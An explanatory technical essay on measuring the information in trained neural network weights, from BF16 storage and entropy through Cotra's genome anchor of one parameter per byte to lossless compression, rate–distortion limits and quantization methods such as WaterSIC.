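# How much information trained neural network weights contain, and what a parameter is worth in genomic bits

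## Parameters, number formats and bits

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets them by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. People usually describe a model's size by its parameter count, but this count is a poor guide to how much information the network holds. Each parameter takes up a fixed number of bits in memory, commonly 16, and a large share of those bits may not affect what the network does. The size of that share depends on how one defines information, and researchers use at least five different definitions.

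### Weights and matrices

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, divide parameters into weights and biases. The difference is easiest to see in a single unit, the smallest working part of a network. A unit takes some input numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed curve. With three inputs, the total is

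z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

*Neural Networks* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a chapter from an earlier draft of the same book, gives the example of a unit with four parameters, which are the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give z = 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, then turns 0.87 into an output of 0.70.

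Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design every unit in a layer receives the same inputs. The layer's weights form a matrix W, with one row per unit and one column per input. The layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, b is the list of biases and σ is the curve, and passes the result to the next layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights but only 4,096 biases, which is why most people say "weights" to mean all the parameters. A language model is largely a stack of such matrices, and its parameter count is approximately the total number of entries in them.

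### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are random numbers and the network's output is noise. For a language model, training then consists of one exercise repeated an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave the right token a low probability. It also computes the gradient, which tells, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Every weight then moves a small step the other way:

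new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight of 0.30 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.28 after one update. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, using updates like this on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

The program estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so chance partly determines the path the weights take. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, generally end with different weights but very similar abilities. Some of the digits in a finished model therefore reflect accidents of the run rather than anything about language. Any measure of information must either count those digits or include a principled way to exclude them.

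### How BF16 stores a number

A computer has to cut every weight off at some finite precision. The usual format for large language models is BF16, short for "brain floating point", which spends 16 bits on each number. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, give the layout: 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

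where the mantissa bits are the binary digits after the point. The exponent fixes the rough size of the number and the mantissa fills in the detail.

BF16 cannot exactly represent the weight 0.2 from the unit above. The nearest pattern is 0 01111100 1001101. The sign bit 0 means positive. The exponent bits encode 124, so the scale is 2^(124 − 127), or 1/8. The mantissa bits encode 77, so the multiplier is 1 + 77/128 = 1.6015625. The stored value is therefore 1.6015625/8 = 0.2001953125. The next value down is 0.19921875, so BF16 keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. The older 32-bit format also has 8 exponent bits and so covers a similar range, but it has far finer steps and uses twice the memory.

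For a model with 8 billion parameters the sum is short:

8,000,000,000 × 16 bits = 128,000,000,000 bits = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues list 16.06 gigabytes for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has slightly more than the 8 billion parameters in its name. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama they list about 812 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors can hold. These memory requirements explain why engineers have put so much work into shrinking models, and much of the evidence on how many bits a weight needs is a by-product of that work.

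### Bits, entropy and loss

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With n bits you can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so 3 bits are enough to identify one of eight horses. A byte is 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 possibilities, and a BF16 weight takes up two bytes.

When some possibilities are likelier than others, a clever code can do better than a fixed number of bits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, borrow a standard example in which a gambler sends a bookmaker the name of one horse out of eight, race after race. Suppose the gambler backs the horses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. Short codes for the favourites (0 for the first, 10 for the second, 110 for the third) and six-bit codes for the outsiders bring the average message down from 3 bits to 2. No lossless code can average less. That floor is the entropy of the source:

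H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If all eight horses are equally likely, the entropy returns to 3 bits and the clever code saves no space. Similarly, a file that stores each weight in 16 bits may contain less than 16 bits of entropy per weight.

Cross-entropy is the average number of bits per token needed to encode a text using a model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Each token needs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 needs log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per word. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each needs 0.92. Cross-entropy is the loss that language-model training reduces. Programs often compute it with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

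Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. The two colour models have perplexities of 3 and 1.89. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely words.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the extra cost of coding with the wrong probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

If the colours come up with frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a code built for equal frequencies wastes 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits per word. This waste is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and it is zero only when they match. It is not symmetric. If the colours were equally frequent and the code were built for 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the waste would be 0.74 bits per word. Researchers who compress a model often use KL divergence to compare the compressed model's next-token probabilities with the original's.

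### Five meanings of "information in the weights"

None of these definitions directly gives a number for a trained network. Entropy is a property of a source that could have produced many different messages, and a trained network is a single message. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) similarly notes that the weights are fixed once training ends, and that standard information measures can break down when applied to a fixed function. Getting a number also requires choosing a code, an error tolerance or a body of data, and different choices lead to different quantities.

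| Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact file content | How many bits does it take to restore every stored weight perfectly? |
| Content within a tolerated error | How many bits does it take to restore a network that works almost as well? |
| Memorized data | How many bits of its training data can the network give back? |
| Description length | How many bits does it take to send the data by way of the network, counting the network too? |
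| Training recipe | How many bits specify the code, data, settings and random seed that produce the weights? |

Exact content is the strictest standard, because a copy with one wrong bit fails. It therefore includes every chance detail of the training run as well as whatever the network has learned.

A weight takes far fewer bits to specify when it doesn't have to be exact. *Neural Networks* describes a unit that computes logical AND, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, with both weights at 1 and the bias at −1. If the second weight and the bias stay fixed, any first weight above 0 and up to 1 gives the right output for all four possible inputs. If we expected beforehand that this weight could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, half of that range works, and specifying that half takes 1 bit, in effect the weight's sign, compared with 16 bits to store the weight in BF16.

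Achille and colleagues turn this idea into a general definition. Choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the data, and a distribution Q afterwards that covers settings that work. Then look for the Q that minimizes

(average loss under Q) + β × KL(Q‖P)

The KL term is the information in the weights, and in the AND example it is exactly 1 bit. The number β sets how much the loss must fall to justify one more bit, so raising β favours less precise weights and a worse network. The definition therefore produces a curve of bits against loss, and Achille and colleagues care more about the shape of that curve than about any single point on it. They also concede that P is arbitrary, much like a choice of unit, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single figure.

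The amount of data a network has memorized is a different quantity, because it concerns the training set more than the file. Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin. The labels contain 1,000 bits that can't be predicted from the pictures, so a network that returns all of them correctly must hold at least 1,000 bits about them. Bernstein and Yue (2021) reverse this argument in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*. If a network fits n yes-or-no labels after extracting far fewer than n bits from them, it must have found some regularity instead of memorizing them.

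Description length counts the bits needed to describe the network plus the bits needed to encode the data with it. Suppose a sender has a million tokens to transmit, at 16 bits each under a plain code. A network that predicts them at a cross-entropy of 4 bits per token shrinks the text from 16 million bits to 4 million, but the receiver also needs the network. The total is shorter only if the network itself fits into less than 12 million bits. A big network that predicts very well can therefore have a longer total description than a small one that predicts fairly well.

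Unlike the others, the recipe need not mention the weights at all. Its theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Bernstein and Yue describe an extreme version, in which a sender draws random weight settings from a pseudorandom generator until one fits the training data. A receiver with the same generator can rebuild that exact network from the seed and the number of draws. If one setting in a million fits, the count takes about 20 bits, and with better than 99.9 percent probability no more than 30, however many parameters the network has. Nobody could carry out this search for a large language model, but the argument shows that a very long file can have a very short description. It also explains why Bernstein and Yue think the number of weights is usually a bad proxy for the information stored. When many settings solve the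 same problem, it takes fewer bits to find one of them than to specify a particular one.

The five quantities can differ widely, and the clearest example is an untrained network whose 8 billion weights come from a random-number generator. A compressor that uses only the frequency of each value would still need tens of billions of bits to restore the file. The amount of memorized data is zero. The content is also close to zero within any sensible tolerance, because another set of random weights would be just as useless. The recipe is a few lines of code and a seed. Training changes all of these amounts, but there is no reason to expect it to bring them closer to each other.

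*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which estimates when AI might transform the economy, includes the hypothesis that such an AI would have about one parameter for each byte of human DNA. A byte of DNA is 8 bits and a BF16 parameter occupies 16, so whether one parameter per byte is a fair rate depends on which of the five quantities we use as a parameter's worth in bits.

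## The genome anchor and its rate of one parameter per byte

Cotra's July 2020 draft report estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked to biology for quantities of about the right size. She gave each of six hypotheses, which she calls anchors, a probability of being roughly right.

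She measures computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as an addition or multiplication). The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and about age 32, and the evolution anchor from the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. For three neural network anchors, she assumes a model with somewhat more computing power than a brain and as many parameters as an ordinary network of that power. These three anchors differ in the length of the tasks the model has to practise. For the genome anchor, she assumes the same computing power but takes the number of parameters from human DNA.

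| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Combined with trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms, this mixture gave a median date in the early 2050s. That now looks far too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this mainly to underestimating how fast algorithms would improve, which doesn't settle whether the genome anchor counted parameters sensibly.

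### Why the genome

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes, each of which directed the growth of a large brain, rather than searching through possible brains directly. Human researchers might be able to do something similar.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra places the genome anchor conceptually halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. The lifetime anchor supposes that researchers can more or less write down the program by which a baby's brain develops, leaving only one childhood's worth of learning. The evolution anchor supposes that they have to repeat the whole search that produced that program. The genome anchor supposes that they must find something as large as the genome, but can search for it about as efficiently as they now train ordinary networks.

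### From base pairs to parameters

DNA is a sequence of base pairs, and each position can take one of four values (G, C, A or T). Choosing among four possibilities takes 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs, so

3,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits = 750,000,000 bytes

Cotra takes the genome's size of 750 megabytes from Wikipedia and, in a footnote, quotes a mouse genetics text to explain why each base pair holds 2 bits. At one parameter per byte, the model has about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, and each corresponds to 8 bits of DNA.

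She gives no argument for that rate. She says that the 750-megabyte figure is probably not very uncertain, and that information in the genome is a much less troublesome concept than the computing power of a brain, though she adds that she hasn't looked into it. Both remarks concern the size of the genome, not how many parameters a given amount of DNA should correspond to. A reader could accept 6 billion bits and still have no reason to divide by 8. The byte is a convention of computer engineering. Counting one parameter per base pair would give 3 billion parameters, and counting one per bit would give 6 billion.

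Cotra says she centred the distribution on 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters for simplicity, without trying to work out how she would shift it, so it would be unfair to treat that figure as a considered estimate. She allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side, which gives a range from under a million parameters to 750 billion. She copied this spread from her estimate of how much larger or smaller than a brain a transformative model might be, rather than deriving it from the exchange rate. If we read the whole spread as doubt about the exchange rate anyway, it runs from 8,000 bits per parameter down to 0.008. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the draft, she also warned that many of the inputs were not yet settled.

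In a footnote, Cotra names two factors that a more careful estimate would probably have to consider. One is how human-designed architectures would compare with the genome. If they use their parameters less efficiently than evolution used DNA, the model needs more of them. The other is what fraction of the genome is devoted to the relevant features of brain development. DNA that matters only to the liver presumably shouldn't count, which lowers the number of parameters. The two corrections may or may not cancel, and Cotra doesn't estimate the size of either. She did make a correction of the first kind for computing power, where she raised her estimate for the brain tenfold.

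### The training formula

Training computation under the genome anchor comes from the same formula as for the neural network anchors:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. For a language model, that would be the time it takes to process three or four words, which is what a person normally reads in a second. Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP. She starts from about 10¹⁵ for the human brain, reasoning that it has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is worth one to ten operations. The extra factor of ten is the net effect of two adjustments. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which lowers the requirement, but human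 designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, which raises it by more.

H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds that make up one data point. Cotra explains it through examples in the interview with Filan. A language model predicts a word and gets feedback immediately. A model that plays the strategy video game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game before it gets feedback on whether it won. For an animal under natural selection, one data point is a life, and the feedback is whether it reproduced. The genome anchor assumes horizons of this last kind, from 1 to 32 subjective years with an average of about 5, because evolution presumably selected for abilities whose benefits take that long to appear, such as learning quickly from little experience.

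The model needs K × P^α data points, where P is its number of parameters and K and α are constants. Rohin Shah explains where α comes from in his summary of the draft, a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*. Many theoretical results imply that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α 1. Experiments on language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* suggested 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, while *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* found 1.39 across a wider range of tasks. Cotra gave more weight to the language-model results and chose a median of 0.8.

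The genome anchor fixes F separately from P, so P affects the training computation only through the amount of data. In an ordinary network, more parameters also mean more computation at every step. With α at 0.8, a tenfold increase in P multiplies the training computation by about 6.3.

In an example elsewhere in the draft, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. If we put the genome's numbers into the formula with those constants, the model needs

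1,700 × (7.5 × 10⁸)^0.8 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁰ data points

At 5 subjective years per data point (about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds) and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the total is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, ten times Cotra's median of 3 × 10³³. Multiplying single values is only a rough check, because Cotra combined whole probability distributions. Shah found a gap of the same size, in the opposite direction, when multiplying medians for the neural network anchors. Working backwards from Cotra's median gives about 2 billion data points, or two or three per parameter. Even that lower figure implies some 10 billion subjective years of training.

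The genome anchor's median is about 30,000 times lower than the long-task neural network anchor's, entirely because its parameter count, P, is smaller. The neural network anchor has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 400,000 times as many. Both anchors use the same F, and their horizons are similar (if anything, the genome anchor's are longer).

### Two readings of the hypothesis

Taken literally, the hypothesis claims that researchers in 2020 could have designed, within two to five years, an architecture for a transformative model with only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Cotra is quite sceptical of this. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and this one would perform millions. She regards such a design as a large step from machine learning towards ordinary programming, in which people have to understand a problem well enough to write down the solution.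 It would also have saved a great deal of money, so somebody would probably have done it already if it were easy. Researchers would need either to work out how the genome directs the growth of a brain or to invent something equally good.

Even if such an architecture were found, standard training might not work on it. Gradients might be unavailable or the search might be inefficient, and then the data requirement would grow faster with P than it does for present networks. Shah gave the genome anchor no weight, partly for this reason. In the interview with Filan, Cotra says the design could be a single model with "weirdly few parameters" and a lot of computation, or a two-stage system in which the small set of parameters specifies how a larger model develops. She calls both weird and says attempts at the two-stage kind hadn't worked very well.

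Cotra finds a looser reading more plausible. Here the model is an ordinary, very large network, and the genome only limits how many of its training episodes have to be long. A toy example of hers shows how this could work. An agent has to learn to control a complicated body, which takes a huge number of lessons one time step long. It also has to learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. That lesson is long but very simple, so a few examples are enough. With N short lessons and M long ones, the average horizon is

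(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

A million short lessons and ten long ones average about 1.1 steps. The genome's small size may suggest that people, too, have relatively little to learn that takes years to test. Cotra calls this small part the "hard core" of long-horizon behaviour and uses the genome to estimate its size. The short lessons would add little to the total compute, because her median for a network trained only on short tasks is 10³¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the genome anchor's.

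This reading, though, makes it harder to say what one parameter per byte means. P, at 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, stands for the part of a much larger network that long-horizon skills would take up, and Cotra says in another passage that it is unclear whether a network's capacity divides among skills in this way at all. She assigned the anchor its 10 percent mostly because of this reading, though she didn't see the genome as strongly privileged over other ways to estimate the number of long episodes.

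Cotra's main evidence against both readings is a test involving mice. A mouse genome is about the same size as a human one, so at one parameter per byte it is also worth 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Suppose that a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, running on 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, could be trained to pick up new video games, with one subjective hour per data point. Cotra estimates that training it as an ordinary network of 3 × 10⁹ parameters would cost about $200 million, so she isn't surprised that nobody had done it. With the mouse genome's parameter count, her estimate falls to $2.25 million. Various attempts had failed to produce such a model by 2020, and she counts this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

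The test is weaker than it looks because its two cost estimates assume different amounts of data per parameter. The $200 million figure for the ordinary network uses the formula with K = 1,700, or about 22 data points per parameter, while the $2.25 million figure for the genome-sized model assumes only one. With the same formula, the genome-sized model would cost about $77 million. The lack of a $77 million effort to learn video games is much weaker evidence about the genome anchor than the lack of a $2 million one.

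### What the rate depends on

For one parameter per byte to give a sensible amount of training computation, three premises have to hold.

1. **The genome is the right object to match.** Adults know a great deal that isn't in their DNA. One commenter on the draft argued that the genome corresponds to the settings of a learning algorithm, and that the synapses of an adult brain are the proper counterpart of trained parameters.
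2. **Genomic bits trade for parameters at a fixed rate.** There has to be some number of bits that a parameter is worth, stable enough across networks and training methods to serve as a conversion factor. If there is, it also has to be somewhere near 8.
3. **Parameter count determines how much data training needs.** K and α come from ordinary networks. A model that packed more information into each parameter might need more data for each one, and then a lower parameter count would save less computation than the formula implies.

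Measurements on trained networks can test the fixed-rate premise fairly directly and have some bearing on the premise about data. They can't show whether the genome is the right thing to match, which depends on how brains develop and how researchers end up building AI.

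## Bits needed to reproduce the weights exactly or within a set error

Lossless compression reduces a BF16 model from 16 bits per weight to about 10.5 to 11, and nearly all of those remaining bits come from the number format. A copy that may differ slightly from the original needs far fewer bits. Information theory gives a formula for how many, at least for weights that look like random noise.

### Lossless compression of BF16 weights

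Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of each part of a BF16 number in several recent language models. The sign and mantissa had close to their full 1 and 7 bits of entropy, so a compressor can remove almost nothing from them. The exponent had only about 2.6 bits of entropy in its 8 bits. BF16 can represent numbers up to about 10³⁸, but the weights span a tiny part of that range, and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred.

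The DFloat11 compressor gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes, and copies the sign and mantissa unchanged. It shrinks Llama 3.1 405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, or about 10.9 bits per weight. Decompression restores every bit, so the model's outputs are identical.

Other measurements agree. *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, for a total of about 10.6 bits per weight. Three exponent values covered more than two thirds of the weights, and seven covered more than 95 percent. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) found about 10.5 bits per weight for the Llama 3 family.

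To see how much of this is due to training, we can run the same calculation on random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1 and rounded to BF16. About 27 percent fall between 1 and 2 in size, 30 percent between 1/2 and 1, 19 percent between 1/4 and 1/2, and 10 percent between 1/8 and 1/4. Each of these ranges has its own exponent. The exponent has an entropy of 2.54 bits and the full BF16 number has 10.46 bits, almost exactly the same as in the trained models. The exponent entropy of real models may be slightly higher just because some layers have larger weights than others.

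The total also depends on the precision of the storage format. The 32-bit format has 16 more mantissa bits than bfloat16, and for Gaussian draws those bits are practically random, so the same noise would have an entropy of about 26.5 bits. Because changing only the storage format can add 16 bits, this figure can't measure what a network has learned.

These entropies depend only on how often each value occurs, so a compressor that found relationships between weights could do better. Lifar and colleagues tried two general-purpose compressors that also look for repeated patterns, Zstandard and LZMA, on two layers of a small Llama model after rounding the weights to about 2 bits each. The compressed files took 2.0 to 2.2 bits per weight, slightly more than the entropy of the individual values. This makes simple repetition unlikely but doesn't exclude subtler structure.

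### Is a four-bit model mostly redundant?

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, report much larger savings for models already rounded to 4 bits. They measured the entropy of models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters in several formats, and found only 0.6 to 1.0 bits per weight in INT4, which stores each weight as one of 16 integers. They describe the redundancy of such formats as six- to tenfold, although 4 bits divided by 0.6 to 1.0 gives four- to sevenfold. If the INT4 result held for the 4-bit models people use, a working language model would fit into 1 bit or less per weight.

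It probably doesn't hold for them, because the result depends on how the weights were scaled before rounding. Suppose a whole matrix shares one scale and its largest weight is 20 standard deviations from zero. The integers from 0 to 7 have to cover that distance, so each step is about 2.9 standard deviations wide, and 85 percent of Gaussian weights round to zero. The entropy is then 0.77 bits per weight, within the range that Tan and colleagues report. Such a file compresses well because rounding has already removed most of the information in the weights.

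Lifar and colleagues used a much more careful method to reduce Llama-3.2-1B to 1 bit per weight, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose from 9.76 to 82. It stayed above 30 even after they tuned the scales on similar text. A 4-bit file that shrinks losslessly to less than 1 bit per weight holds no more information than a 1-bit model, so there is no reason to expect it to work better.

The common 4-bit formats give each small block of weights its own scale, and lossless compression would shrink them only modestly. Tan and colleagues found that storage was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the entropy for AWQ, a 4-bit format of this kind, and SmoothQuant, an 8-bit one. *HyperQuant* (Domb, Sackstein and Solberg, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for HIGGS, which rounds weights to a list of values chosen to suit a Gaussian. At 3 to 5 bits per weight, the entropy was 0.6 to 5.9 percent below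 the storage.

### Reordering hidden units

A file also records the order of the hidden units in each layer, which is arbitrary. If we swap two units in a layer and move all their weights with them, the network computes exactly the same function, so a sender could use whichever order takes the fewest bits to encode. A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders, so choosing the order saves at most log₂(n!) bits.

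Llama-3-8B has 14,336 hidden units in each of its feed-forward blocks (the parts of the network that process one token at a time). Each unit has three sets of 4,096 weights, two for its inputs and one for its output.

log₂(14,336!) ≈ 177,000 bits

14,336 × 3 × 4,096 ≈ 176,000,000 weights

Leaving out the order of the units saves about 0.001 bit per weight, because specifying a unit's place in the order takes 12 or 13 bits and each unit has 12,288 weights. The number of equivalent orderings is very large, but the total saving in bits is only its base-2 logarithm.

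### Measuring the error of a copy

To go much below 10 bits per weight, we have to accept a copy with slightly different weights, and we need a way to measure the difference. The average squared difference between old and new weights is a simple measure, but it treats errors in all weights as equally harmful. Because a weight multiplies an input, an error in it does more harm when that input tends to be large.

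Most methods therefore compare the layer's outputs. If W is the original matrix, Ŵ the copy and x the input, the layer should produce Wx and produces Ŵx instead. The layer-output error is the average squared difference between the two over typical inputs. It equals

tr[(W − Ŵ) Σ (W − Ŵ)ᵀ]

divided by the number of weights. Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ is a table of how the inputs vary: its entry for inputs i and j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. Engineers estimate Σ by running sample text, known as calibration data, through the model.

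If an output is a weighted sum of two uncorrelated inputs with average squares of 9 and 1, an error of 0.1 in the first weight adds 0.09 to the average squared output error, and the same error in the second adds 0.01. If the two inputs are instead always equal, and one weight is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the errors cancel. A good rounding method can use such cancellations, so it shouldn't always round each weight to the nearest available value.

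### The rate–distortion function

The simplest case has unrelated inputs of equal size, so that only the squared error of the weights matters. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance σ², the fewest bits per weight that keep the average squared error down to D are

R = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

If the weights are treated as a Gaussian source with variance σ², the rate–distortion function gives D = σ² × 2^(−2R), where D is the mean squared error and R is the number of bits per weight. Each further bit therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter. One bit leaves a squared error of 25 percent of the variance, two bits 6.25 percent, three 1.56 percent and four 0.39 percent. Intuitively, each extra bit halves the range in which a weight could lie, and halving an error quarters its square.

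No code can beat this limit on average, and a code can approach it only by describing many weights together. Rounding each weight separately to one of four fixed values leaves an error of at least 11.75 percent, nearly twice the limit. The error is lowest when the four values are about ±0.45 and ±1.51 standard deviations.

Two changes reduce the error. One is to round weights to an unbounded, evenly spaced grid and then compress the resulting integers losslessly, so that common values get short codes. The other is to round several weights at once to the nearest point of a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in several dimensions. Rounding weights separately divides space into cubes, and the corners of a cube are far from its centre. A good lattice has rounder cells, so the average distance to the nearest point is smaller. Domb and colleagues list how far the error of various lattices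 exceeds the minimum with lossless compression. An even grid in one dimension has 1.42 times the minimum error, and the E₈ lattice, in eight dimensions, has 1.22 times.

| Method at 2 bits per weight | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Four fixed values, one weight at a time | 11.75% |
| Even grid with lossless coding | about 9% |
| E₈ lattice with lossless coding | about 8% |
| Theoretical limit | 6.25% |

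The two middle figures are estimates, because the factors 1.42 and 1.22 are exact only when the grid is very fine. An even grid uses about 0.25 bits more per weight than the limit, and E₈ uses about 0.15 bits more. A better arrangement of grid points can therefore save only a fraction of a bit per weight, and most of the remaining room for improvement lies in the inputs.

### Waterfilling

Weights that multiply larger inputs deserve more bits. If the inputs are unrelated and input i has an average square of λᵢ, an error in weight i counts λᵢ times. In *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) explain the optimal rule for dividing bits among the weights in this case, known as reverse waterfilling.

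1. Choose a water level τ, the most error that any one input may contribute.
2. Work out how much error each weight would cause with no bits at all. A copy that sets the weight to zero has an average error of σ²λᵢ.
3. If σ²λᵢ is at or below the water level, give the weight no bits and leave it at zero.
4. Otherwise give it ½ log₂(σ²λᵢ/τ) bits, just enough to bring its error down to τ.
5. Add up the bits. If the total is over budget, raise the water level, and if there are bits to spare, lower it.

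Suppose that σ² is 1 and that four inputs have average squares of 16, 4, 1 and 1/4.

| Average square of input | Bits, water level 1/4 | Error | Bits, water level 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

If every weight received 1.5 bits, the average error would be 0.66 instead of 0.25. Reducing it to 0.25 would take 2.2 bits for every weight.

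With equal bits, the error depends on the arithmetic mean of the λs. With waterfilling, it depends on their geometric mean (the nth root of their product), as long as every weight is above the water level. Waterfilling then saves half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean, about 0.7 bits in this example. The saving is zero if all inputs are equally large and grows as they become more uneven.

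Real inputs are also correlated. The textbook remedy is to rotate the inputs into uncorrelated directions and apply water-filling there. The receiver would need the rotation matrix to undo this, but that matrix is about as large as the weights, so sending it would use up the saving.

### WaterSIC and the gap of GPTQ

At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Lifar and colleagues presented WaterSIC, a method that gets the benefit of waterfilling without sending the rotation. It goes through the inputs in their ordinary order and measures how much of each one can't be predicted by a weighted sum of the earlier inputs.

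An example with two inputs shows why this works. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The textbook rotation gives two uncorrelated directions with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, whose product is 0.36. If we instead take the inputs in order, the first has variance 1 and the second has 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 left after we predict what we can from the first, so the product is again 0.36. The two products are equal for any number of inputs. Their geometric means are therefore equal too, and the geometric mean determines the best possible error when bits are plentiful.

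WaterSIC uses these leftover variances to set a separate grid for each column of the weight matrix (all the weights that multiply one input). Inputs with more new variation get finer grids. It rounds the columns one at a time, adjusting the remaining columns to offset the errors so far, and compresses the resulting integers losslessly. Each column also needs a 16-bit number for its grid spacing, which adds 0.004 bits per weight when a column has 4,096 weights.

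For Gaussian weights, Lifar and colleagues prove that this comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the theoretical limit, however the inputs are correlated. The gap comes from rounding to an evenly spaced grid instead of an ideal high-dimensional one. The theorem applies in the limit of very small error and very long columns, so the 0.255 figure is not guaranteed at 1 or 2 bits per weight, where it serves only as a guide.

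GPTQ, the widely used method from which WaterSIC takes its column-by-column rounding, uses the same grid for every column. By the same theorem, GPTQ loses the 0.255 bits plus half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the leftover variances. If two inputs are so alike that only one ten-thousandth of the second's variance is new, this extra loss is 2.8 bits per weight, and it grows without limit as the inputs become more alike.

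In practice, the columns get very different numbers of bits. When Lifar and colleagues compressed two layers of Llama-3.2-1B to an average of about 2 bits per weight, the column with the most bits in each matrix got between 3.4 and 4.5 per weight. Some inputs in the early layers hardly vary, and WaterSIC sets all of their weights to zero.

The full method includes several corrections that the theory doesn't cover, such as compensating for errors from earlier layers. Its perplexities on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, are as follows.

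| Bits per weight | Error at the Gaussian limit | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22.43 | 47.15 | 82.44 |
| 2 | 6.25% | 6.57 | 8.93 | 16.19 |
| 3 | 1.56% | 5.65 | 6.65 | 10.57 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 5.51 | 6.26 | 9.92 |
| 16 (original) | – | 5.47 | 6.14 | 9.76 |

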